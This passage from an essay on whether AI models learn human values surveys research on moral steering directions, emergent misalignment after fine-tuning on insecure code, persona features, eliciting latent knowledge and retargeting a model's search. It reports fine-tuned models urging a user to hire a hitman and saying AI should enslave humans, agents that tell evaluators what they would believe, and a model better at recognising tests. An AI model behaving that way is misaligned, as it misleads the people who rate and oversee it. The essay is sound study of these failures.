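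Researchers can also elicit moral judgements without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) did this with base models by searching for a set of mutually coherent answers. Among the moral frameworks, the method's relative gains were largest on questions about justice and common sense. This makes it less likely that the labels create the moral knowledge researchers find. It only partly answers the objection, because people still chose the questions and decided which were about justice.

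### Whose values does the model represent?

The scenarios are mostly in English, as is most of the writing that many models learn from. Han and colleagues found that directions extracted from English replies also changed a model's answers in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. But they used translations of the same questionnaire, so the Korean results, for example, don't show that the directions represent what people in Korea value.

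*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that some features inside the models it examines group by culture and geography, so the models do represent differences between societies. When a prompt doesn't specify a culture, however, the models overwhelmingly default to English-speaking ones. A researcher who averaged activations over "good" and "bad" actions without specifying a culture might therefore find what is good by the standards of a few societies, even if the model also represented the standards of others.

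Cultural values may be hard to adjust separately. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along one cultural dimension consistently shifted a model's answers along another. The model may have learned that the two dimensions go together in real societies, or it may confuse them, as Qwen2.5 7B confuses morality with price. The targets were national averages, which hide disagreement within each country, so the experiment can't show whether the model understands any particular person's values.

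### Clear cases and trade-offs

*Value Entanglement* reports a correlation of 0.97 with human moral ratings across 17 actions, but this is weak evidence for the discovery view over the construction view. The actions include attacking a crowd and rescuing orphaned siblings from separation, about which almost everyone agrees, and the construction view also allows for settled answers in cases like these. The two views differ in their predictions about trade-offs, for which much less evidence is available.

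Reblitz-Richardson studied how models represent dilemmas between two moral foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. If the model represented this simply as care plus authority, the direction for such dilemmas should lie close to the plane containing the directions for care and authority. But on average, the two relevant foundations accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for foundations that weren't involved. Some of the rest may be noise, because each direction came from only 16 pairs of sentences. A direction that distinguishes dilemmas from neutral sentences also doesn't show how the model would resolve the dilemmas.

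Xu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found scenarios in which the probe for duties and the probe for consequences gave confident but conflicting predictions, and had models respond to each scenario ten times. The answers varied more than in scenarios where the probes agreed. Supporters of the construction view could take this as a sign that there was no settled trade-off for the models to learn. But Xu and colleagues did not control for the scenarios' difficulty, and a model may also answer inconsistently when a question has a definite answer that it can't work out.

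## Is there one direction for good and bad?

Researchers can also train a model to behave badly in one way and see what else changes. If its behaviour gets worse in unrelated ways, the model may have a single variable for how good or bad something is, and the training may have shifted it. That variable would be an obvious place to look for a concept of human values.

### Training on insecure code

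In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a programming request answered with code that had a security flaw, with no warning to the user.

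The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. When another user asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A second model judged about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight test questions to be misaligned, and none of the original GPT-4o's answers. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

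Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had this effect. Training on the same insecure code also didn't have it when the user in the training examples had asked for such code, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention the answers imply, which is bad when a programmer hides a flaw in a customer's software but not when a teacher shows the same flaw to students.

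Fine-tuning on number sequences can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and it often answered with numbers like 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned another copy on these sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions were formatted like the training examples.

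One possible explanation is that fine-tuning reversed a list of prohibitions GPT-4o had learned in post-training. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had no post-training, and it also gave misaligned answers. However, the model answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. This sometimes made it hard to tell a harmful answer from more insecure code.

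If this result holds, a model can learn from human text alone that hidden security flaws have something in common with murder and tyranny. But these are clear cases, where both views predict agreement, so the result supports the discovery view only if the variable behind it also covers harder cases.

### The case for a shared direction

If a single variable is responsible, different kinds of harmful training should change a model in the same direction. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that this happens. They compared average activations to find a direction for misalignment in each fine-tuned model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, or angles of less than 37°. Adding such a direction to a model's activations could make its answers misaligned,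 and removing it could reduce the misalignment.

In 2026 the same four researchers asked why models don't learn only the bad habit in the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its examples either by learning to give bad medical advice or by learning to be harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. We would expect this if the model already had a general variable for good and bad, because fine-tuning could then shift that variable instead of building a special rule for medicine.

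Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no meaningful example of a run that learned the advice equally well but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. All the runs may have arrived at the same solution, so this doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare.

Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of harmful training cause misalignment partly through the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, by their connection to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five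 in all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sport.

### Where the direction stops working

In all three of those datasets, people ask for advice and receive bad advice. Li and colleagues tested whether the directions would still match if the format changed. They rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content the same. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the model might say it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also causes emergent misalignment.

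| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 40° |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | 92° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 37° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 63° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | 97° |

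Switching the subject from medicine to music changed the direction less than writing the same medical advice as code did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each direction represents only how bad the model's behaviour is.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which originally gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. If both directions had represented the same general variable, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

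The insecure-code direction may be a bad estimate of the single variable because it mixes harmfulness with looking like code. A better method might separate the two and find a component that the code and advice directions share. But if format can affect the directions this much, some of the agreement between the advice datasets may also come from their shared format, which weakens the original evidence for a single variable.

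Emergent misalignment is also less general than the early examples suggest. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 chatbot prompts was from the training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

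*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the spread of bad behavior depended more on how similar the task was than on how similar the subject was. A model trained to be a bad tutor also tutored badly in many other subjects, but behaved badly much less on other tasks. A single variable could still explain this if training changed it more in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones, so the uneven spread is weaker evidence against a single variable than the failed removal is.

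### How easily can training reverse it?

Some researchers had reported that a little good training quickly repairs a misaligned model, as if turning back a dial. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training Qwen2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, the repair seemed to take only about 40 good examples. The misalignment rate fell sharply and stayed low even when the bad advice returned.

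But the good answers in their dataset were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the quick repair largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they went back to the bad advice. So the first result depended partly on answer length. They also could not reproduce a sudden change inside the model that earlier researchers linked to the start of misalignment.

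Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, and they studied only one model and mainly one dataset. Their results are a reason to be careful when interpreting the repairs, but they don't show that answer length caused the original effect.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Most studies report one number, the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called EMERGE to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately: abuse, hostility to human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

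They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 versions, and tested each version on subjects outside its training data. For each behaviour, they compared the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards has made half of the largest possible increase, so its shift is 0.5. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on harmless answers to mostly the same prompts. The average shift was 0.233 after training on harmful answers and −0.023 after training on harmless ones, so the effect depends on what the answers contain.

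Models with similar overall scores often behaved differently. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference was most often in deception. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset produced a score of 0.00 on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

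This counts against the simplest version of the single-variable account, in which all behaviours get worse together in fixed proportion. But Domingues and colleagues also report a result that seems to support a single variable. After they subtracted each dataset's average, one component accounted for 77.5% of the variation in the shifts, and all eight behaviours increased along it. A second component, mostly deception, accounted for another 9.8%.

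The first component may only reflect how easily fine-tuning changes each model. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves only the differences between models that had the same training. Some models changed far more than others. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of the Qwen model because of its unusual design. A difference like this would raise or lower all eight behaviours together even if each had its own variable. The 77.5% therefore shows that some models are more susceptible than others, but not that any model has a single direction for good and bad.

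Deception may also be partly separate. In Gemma 4 31B it shifted by 0.425, compared with an average of 0.079 across all behaviours. But the model already deceived in about 70% of the test cases before fine-tuning, so the actual increase was about 12 percentage points.

### Why would one bad habit spread?

Domingues and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation for why fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit can make a model generally harmful. The model may already have learned a harmful persona, which fine-tuning strengthens. It may infer a bad intention from the examples, as Betley and colleagues suggest. Or the explanation may lie in the training process, if general harmfulness is easier to learn than a narrow bad habit. Researchers have supported each explanation with different models and datasets, so nobody can yet say which is best.

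Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) present evidence for the persona explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened several features inside four models, including features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering a single feature could bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on the stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on them did.

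On this account, a model may have learned what villains are like and then started answering as one. It could do this without an accurate concept of goodness, because villains in stories behave worse than most people who do wrong, and their wrongdoing is more obvious.

The blogger Zvi offers a related explanation in *On Emergent Misalignment*. He thinks the models have become "antinormative", doing whatever looks worst instead of pursuing any harmful plan. For example, they say that AI should enslave humanity, which a clever saboteur would not announce. A model needs a fairly good idea of what people approve of to do the opposite so consistently. A commenter Zvi quotes adds that people praise good code and good conduct in the same words, which could lead a model to connect the two.

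The dataset of unpopular tastes fits this suggestion well. Few people think that enjoying out-of-tune recorders is immoral. If one variable covers both this taste and hiring a hitman, it probably represents social disapproval more than moral badness. Cho and colleagues found a similar mixture in a model whose ratings of grammar and prices followed morality.

The explanation from training also has some support. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a website where users vote on them. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. Any fine-tuning may weaken a model's earlier safety training, and misalignment caused this way would not be evidence of how the model represents good and bad.

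### The hopeful reading

When the experiment with insecure code first appeared, some people who worry about AI thought it was good news. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky calling it "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. Yudkowsky took it to suggest that good things, even secure code, had become linked in one central preference. Developers might then get useful work from more capable AIs before those AIs became dangerous. Yudkowsky did not think this changed the eventual outcome, and described this interpretation as extremely speculative. Such a link would also have a drawback, because an AI trained not to improve itself might become worse in every way if it ever broke that rule.

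The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more enthusiastic. In *The Evil Vector*, he compares the result to finding a slider between good and evil that developers could drag wherever they wanted. He adds that this is not evidence for moral realism, because the model presumably learned what people generally regard as good from its training text. The result might therefore support claim B but not claim C. He also warns that the model may have learned only to play good and evil characters, and could go badly wrong in situations unlike any in that text.

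Later evidence makes adjusting a model along a single good–bad direction look less useful. In the Olmo model, the direction for insecure code was almost at right angles to the direction for bad medical advice. A developer who moved the model towards "good" along the first direction could have made its medical advice worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares responded to the hopeful reading in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the result a minor positive update but raise two objections. First, they argue that the direction a model has learned probably isn't goodness itself, because many things correlate with goodness in ordinary cases but not in others. For example, the direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to discovering uncomfortable truths.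 They doubt the outcome would be good if a superintelligent AI pushed the world as far as it could in that direction. Second, an AI may have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

The first objection is an application of Goodhart's law. Suppose x measures how far an AI defers to social consensus, and its learned direction gives a score of x. What people value, in this invented example, is

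x − x²/20

In the AI's training data, x, the amount of deference, lies between 0 and 4. People value the result at 1.8 when x is 2 and at 3.2 when x is 4, so more deference looks better throughout this range. But the true value peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to 0 when x is 20, and reaches −15 when x is 30. An AI that maximised its score would keep increasing x past the peak, and the developers would have had no warning of this from the training data.

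Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models have trouble with trade-offs people find obvious. For example, Llama 2, an older model, refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. A direction that treats cooking as wrong is inaccurate even in an everyday case. We can reasonably expect larger errors from an AI that transforms the world, although this example doesn't show how large they would be in newer models.

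### Is there something for the direction to miss?

The formula in the example assumes a definite amount of deference that people would value most. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write about "real goodness", and so seem to assume that there is something the learned direction could miss. Their objection depends only on claim B, though the phrase may sound like a reference to the moral facts of claim C. If what people value is a definite pattern, an AI's direction can fail to match it.

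The objection can hold even if there is no complete pattern. On the construction view, there may be no correct answer about how much social harmony to give up for an uncomfortable truth until people have worked one out. A direction that gave consensus slightly more or less weight would then not be wrong. But people already have settled views about extreme cases, and almost everyone would reject a world in which nobody could ever discover an unwelcome truth. An AI that brought about such a world by following its direction would have gone wrong on either view.

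The objection therefore assumes only that some questions about what people value have answers. If others have none, the direction can be mistaken in fewer ways, but the worst mistakes are still possible.

The two views also differ on whether improving the direction would be enough. If the discovery view is right, researchers could in principle keep improving it until it matched what people value closely enough for an AI to pursue it. On the construction view, some questions would stay open no matter how good the direction became, and an AI that pursued it hard would answer those questions for people. In the town with the old oak, an AI whose direction slightly favoured playgrounds might cut the tree down before the residents had decided how much it mattered to them.

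## Getting from a learned concept to a goal

Even if an AI has learned a good concept of human values, developers still have to make that concept the goal the AI acts on. They could train the AI on human feedback and hope that it comes to pursue what it already understands, or find the concept inside the AI and connect it to whatever chooses the AI's actions.

### Training with a rater who makes mistakes

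The second half of *Alignment By Default* is about training. Any data developers collect about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. If people rate an AI's work, for example, the ratings record what looked good to them, and an AI that learns to get high ratings may learn to make bad work look good.

Wentworth suggests that poor data might help. An AI that already represents human values can predict most ratings from whether people would value the result. To do better, it would have to learn what mistakes the raters make, which noisy ratings might hide. The AI would then use human values as a proxy for the ratings, which the developers meant to stand for those values.

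Suppose the woman who asked an AI to look after her elderly father visits him every evening and rates his day as good or bad. Appearances fool her on 5% of days, when he is cheerful after a bad day or grumpy after a good one. She also presses the wrong button 20% of the time, at random. The AI could predict her ratings in two ways:

- The value rule: predict "good" if her father had a good day.
- The rater rule: predict "good" if he will seem to have had a good day when she visits.

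The rater rule correctly predicts 80% of her ratings, and the value rule correctly predicts 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. An AI that came to pursue what the rater rule tracks would try to improve his mood at six o'clock and might neglect the rest of his day.

But the AI already has the concept of a good day, and would have to learn what fools his daughter. Suppose the AI settles on whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the rule and the ratings together. If a rule is wrong about a share q of the ratings, each rating takes H(q) bits to describe, where H is the measure of uncertainty used earlier for agreed and contested values. That is 0.778 bits under the value rule and 0.722 under the rater rule. If the rater rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, it wins after

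1000 / (0.778 − 0.722) ≈ 18,000 ratings

The value rule needs some ratings too. Suppose it takes 100 bits to pick out the concept of a good day from everything else the AI knows. If good and bad ratings are equally common, the AI could treat them as coin tosses at 1 bit each, so the value rule is worth adopting only after 100 / (1 − 0.778) ≈ 450 ratings. Between these two points, the AI uses the value rule. The table shows how the range changes with the number of random mistakes:

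| Share of ratings with a random mistake | Value rule starts to win after | Rater rule overtakes it after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 ratings | 3,500 ratings |
| 20% | 450 ratings | 18,000 ratings |
| 40% | 4,300 ratings | 180,000 ratings |

Wentworth calls this range a window. Noise makes the window longer, but more data eventually closes it, so a developer who collected extra ratings to improve the AI could make it worse. The window may also not exist. If the AI needed only 20 extra bits to learn what fools the woman, the rater rule would overtake the value rule after about 360 ratings, before the value rule became worth adopting. Real training doesn't compare descriptions this neatly, and nobody knows how hard it is for an AI to learn a typical rater's mistakes.

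Wentworth expects that even a little data would reveal how most objectives used in practice differ from human values. Developers could try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do what people want. But this would also select for AIs that only appear to work, even if nothing in them intends to deceive. Wentworth estimated 10–20% for the training step and considers this selection the most likely way for it to fail.

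The 10% estimate for the whole route applies only to the short term, and Wentworth suggests perhaps half that for the long term. One aligned AI would not be enough, because it would have to help align more capable successors, and its developers would have no sure way to check that it was aligned. If the route did work, however, the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, so it could design a successor without passing on a small error that grew with each generation.

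### Training with a rater who is always right

Developers could try to remove the mistakes. Suppose a doctor examines the father every evening and tells his daughter what kind of day he had, so that appearances never fool her. The value rule and the rater rule then make the same predictions, and no number of ratings can distinguish them. They would make different predictions only when the doctor stopped visiting and appearances could fool her again.

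The same difficulty arises when developers train an AI to answer questions. In the camera example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI chooses actions that it predicts will look good on camera. If it tampers with the cameras, its predictive model includes the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such an AI to report what it knows. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. The problem is therefore closely related to the pointers problem.

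*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two mappings that training might produce. Direct translation converts what the AI has inferred into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a human would conclude from the observations alone. Suppose the camera in the father's room is replaying yesterday's recording. With direct translation, the AI would tell his daughter that the picture is old and he has fallen. With the human simulator, it would tell her that he is asleep in his chair, because that is what she would conclude from the picture.

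In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that developers cannot be certain of avoiding the second outcome if their training depends only on the AI's behaviour. They use these definitions:

- A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, so their feedback can't depend directly on it.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct.
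- An answer is honest if it is the one the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent has observed.
- An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible at its goal under every change of conditions in a given range.
- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would believe.

A football referee who trusts a good linesman's mistaken flag makes an honest decision that isn't truthful. But Friedl and colleagues prove, for a broad class of simple settings, that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones when its observations determine the answer and its model is accurate enough. Rewarding correct answers in these cases therefore rewards honesty. The difficulty is what the agent will do when nobody can check its answers.

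They prove that if an evaluator makes any learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is robustly capable at earning the reward is an evaluation simulator. The woman's mistakes on the 5% of days when appearances fool her are learnable, unlike the times she presses the wrong button, because the AI can tell from what it observes that she will believe the wrong thing. The theorem doesn't contradict Wentworth's argument, because the window is available only to a learner that hasn't yet learned everything that would improve its score, and a robustly capable agent already has.

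The impossibility theorem supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in a situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. She labels all the training examples correctly, but would miss some subtle bugs. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent could have the goal of saying whether the code is correct, or the goal of saying what the engineer would say.
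2. The engineer is always right during training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Imagine an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. It gets full marks in training.
4. If the training method has no preference among agents that get full marks, it may produce this one.
5. When the agent meets a bug that the engineer would miss, it answers that the code is correct, although its own model implies otherwise.

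Most of the argument depends on the assumption in the fourth step. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. If direct translation were much easier to learn than imitating the evaluator, almost every training run might produce an honest agent. Imitation could also be the easier one to learn, because simulating one engineer could be simpler than translating everything the AI knows. The theorem would hold whether training produced an honest agent 99% or 1% of the time.

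The theorem also applies only if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. It would not apply if developers could train the AI on every situation it would ever meet and judge them all correctly. This is hardly realistic for an AI that people want because it knows things they don't.

The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so the difficulty would remain even if the pointers problem were completely solved. The central step also applies beyond question answering, because Friedl and colleagues prove it as a lemma about any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. "Do what people value" and "do what people approve of" are such a pair if the people who give feedback never approve of anything bad during training but could do so later.

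The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the AI. A developer who could see which variables an agent's answers depended on would have a reason to prefer one agent with a perfect score over another. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to provide this kind of feedback.

Training methods that look at an AI's internal state can still fail to make it report what it knows. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward answers that are sensitive to changes in that state, in the hope that such answers will reflect the AI's knowledge. But the AI could use its internal state as a source of random numbers for choosing between stories that fit the camera images. Its answers would then change with its internal state but still be only guesses about what a human might believe.

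### Choosing the goal directly

Wentworth's alternative is to set the goal by hand. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a method called "Just Retarget the Search", in which developers find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to target that concept.

The AI must therefore contain a general search process that works for many different goals, much as a satnav finds a route to whatever destination the driver enters. We could write its choice as

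chosen plan = the plan a, among those considered, with the highest V(predicted result of a)

Retargeting replaces V with the value concept and leaves the rest unchanged. If it worked, developers would not have to guess which goal the AI learned in training, because they would have set its goal themselves.

They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth thinks they would probably have to express it in terms of the AI's concepts rather than find it ready-made. He thinks they would probably also have to repeat the process during training, so that a misaligned AI never got the chance to act. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He doesn't think the method is reliable enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

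People disagree about whether capable AIs will contain a search process of this kind. A critic in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that searching is inefficient compared with using heuristics, or learned shortcuts. An AI can't examine every possible plan, so it may consider ten or a million, and most of the effort goes into choosing which ones. Suppose a travel agent has spent years learning to find cheap holidays, and always thinks of ten before picking the cheapest. If we changed his final criterion from "cheapest" to "most comfortable", he would pick the most comfortable of ten cheap holidays, and might never think of a more comfortable but expensive option, such as a sleeper train.

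Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points is a useful first guess at the length of the path between them. He also points out that people can take on very different tasks. One colleague's work included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party.

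The critic then asked what retargeting would change in a system that uses search as a tool. In such a system, another part sets many smaller goals for the search. Wentworth answered that developers should replace only the outermost goal. A satnav can still search for the next motorway junction after someone changes the destination. The critic agreed that this might work for a system built that way, but expected real systems to rely much more on skills specific to their training.

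Another commenter gave the example of a chess engine. Stockfish searches for good moves, but much of its strength comes from knowledge about winning. If someone gave it the goal of having as many pawns as possible, its tables of how endgames turn out would be useless. Similarly, an AI that had spent years learning to earn high ratings might be bad at promoting human values if that suddenly became its goal, even if it understood the goal well. One participant replied that such an AI might be good enough, unless it had to compete with AIs that still had their original goals.

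Developers can already give a chatbot a new task by changing its prompt, but this doesn't show that its goal is easy to replace, because they can't tell from the prompt why the model follows it. A model trained on human ratings might carry out each new task only as far as a rater would notice. In that case, changing the prompt wouldn't change the goal that drives the model's behavior.

Researchers have found directions for moral value in language models and used them to change the models' moral judgements. This supports the first step of Wentworth's method better than the other two, because researchers can change a model's answer about whether an action is wrong without finding a process that searches for plans, let alone showing that it could be given a new target. Such interventions can also backfire. In experiments on emergent misalignment, removing a direction found in one badly behaved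 model made another behave worse.

Retargeting the search is still the final step of Wentworth and Lorell's preferred plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, though they present it as one of many possibilities. They first want to understand abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, and they say that how networks represent the world is still a wide-open question. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains how the interpretability team he leads moved to a "more pragmatic vision". One of his examples suggests why people want to look inside models even if they can't yet modify them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, but the model had become much better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

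### Does one concept have to be in charge?

Retargeting assumes that an AI's goal is held in one place. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, and their doubt underlies an objection they make in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: an AI can have a concept of goodness that doesn't drive its behaviour. A little training can get a modern AI to play a virtuous character, and a little more can get it to play a vicious one. ChatGPT will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has then gone on to encourage them.

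In their view, what matters is the whole collection of drives that determines which character the AI plays. They think nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues its one concept of goodness as its abilities and circumstances change, even if that concept were good enough for a superintelligence to pursue.

ChatGPT's behaviour is a clear case of a system that has a concept and doesn't reliably act on it, but it is weaker evidence that developers can't close the gap. People also fail to follow their own good advice, and some of them later learn to follow it.

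A messy collection of drives is less alarming under another view of goals. A person's values may be many influences on decisions, each active in some situations and not in others, rather than a score the person tries to maximize. A man who loves his daughter quickly notices when she is upset, turns down jobs that would keep him away from her, and saves for her education. If he lost one of these habits, he would still love her. He also doesn't look for whatever would most strongly activate his brain's representation of her, which might be a drug or a very convincing film.

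If an AI could value people in this way, its concept of their welfare wouldn't have to be correct for every imaginable plan. It would use the concept to think of plans and choose between them. The AI in the earlier example, which deferred more and more to social consensus, caused a disaster because it kept raising its own score. An AI that cared about people and could think about its own thinking would have a reason to avoid plans that merely fooled its judgement, because those plans wouldn't help people.

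Even an AI like this would have to choose between plans, and choosing the best-looking one favours plans that it has overrated. Suppose all its plans are equally good, but it misjudges each by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will seem 1.5 units better than it is, and the best-looking of a million will seem about 4.9 units better. This is a modest increase for a hundred thousand times as many plans, but it would be much larger if the AI greatly overrated a few plans and its search was good at finding them.

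This approach is therefore most convincing for mistakes that the AI could recognise. The AI would avoid a plan if it could see that the plan only seemed to help people. But if its concept of helping people differed from ours, it would have no reason to treat the difference as a mistake. The approach also assumes an AI that already cares about people, and developers would still need a way to train one.

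### Will a good character stay good?

AI companies may not need to find a search process if they can train an AI to behave like a good person. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, developers could make a concept of goodness the AI's goal by selecting a character who acts on it.

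*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post from March 2026, assumes that this model is roughly correct and argues that it will fail for superintelligence. The training text contains plenty of kind people but no real superintelligent ones. To exceed human ability, developers would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. People instead develop their values by learning about the world, feeling the consequences and trying to make sense of both. The post concludes that even a character who starts with human values would grow into something people would not have chosen to become.

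The author also doubts that a natural abstraction of the good could keep the character on course. Most people who believe in a simple concept of goodness seem to him to leave out or disown much of what he values, and he doesn't trust a preference for simple explanations to find those missing values.

One commenter who disagreed with *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* expects traits strengthened early in training to mostly persist, because a model that becomes superintelligent does not suddenly have to predict what a superintelligence would do. On this view, a powerful AI that turned against people would probably have had bad motives all along. The author replied that reinforcement learning favours reasoning better than any human's, and so strengthens parts of the network that had little to do with imitating people. The commenter accepted some of this, but thought those parts would mostly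 provide problem-solving skills, which don't by themselves give an AI a new goal.

This seems to be the main disagreement, and it is an empirical one. Researchers could measure a model's motives repeatedly while training it on harder problems, although the tests would become less informative if the model learned to recognise them.

Another commenter pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so if that lack is fatal for AI, it might be fatal for them too. A third suggested aiming first for AIs that act as safety researchers of roughly human ability, since the training text contains characters like that, and letting them work on superintelligence. Wentworth's route also relies on one AI to help align the next, and both plans share the difficulty that people would have to know whether the first AI was trustworthy.

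### If some values aren't there to find

If the construction view is right, even a perfect concept of human values leaves some questions open. A developer who accepts this view therefore has more reason to aim for "what the user intends", or for an AI that lets people correct it, than for a fixed concept of human values. She might also want the AI to represent which questions people have settled. Chang's hiring committee needed an AI that waited for its members to commit, and any group facing a hard choice would need the same.

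She could instead aim for what people would want after long reflection. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* finds it hard to imagine how developers would point a search process at such a concept, even if they had taught it to the AI. Another problem, on the construction view, is that different ways of reflecting could lead to different values without any of them being wrong. The complaint that an AI's character would not grow as a human's would then be weaker, since there would be no single mature character it should reach. People could still object that they had not chosen how it grew.

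Honesty would also mean something slightly different. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable value of a variable. This works well for "did my father have a good day?" but less well for "how much of his independence should we give up to keep him safe?" if his family has not yet decided. The honest answer may be that the question is not settled yet, but an AI that had learned always to give its best guess would still offer a guess.

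For unsettled questions like this, the rater's judgement may help to create the answer, so predicting her judgement is not simply a mistake. But this doesn't excuse the AI that worked on the father's mood at six o'clock, because his daughter was wrong about how his day had gone, which is a fact rather than a value she had yet to form. On either view, the AI should report such facts honestly and let her decide what to do about them.

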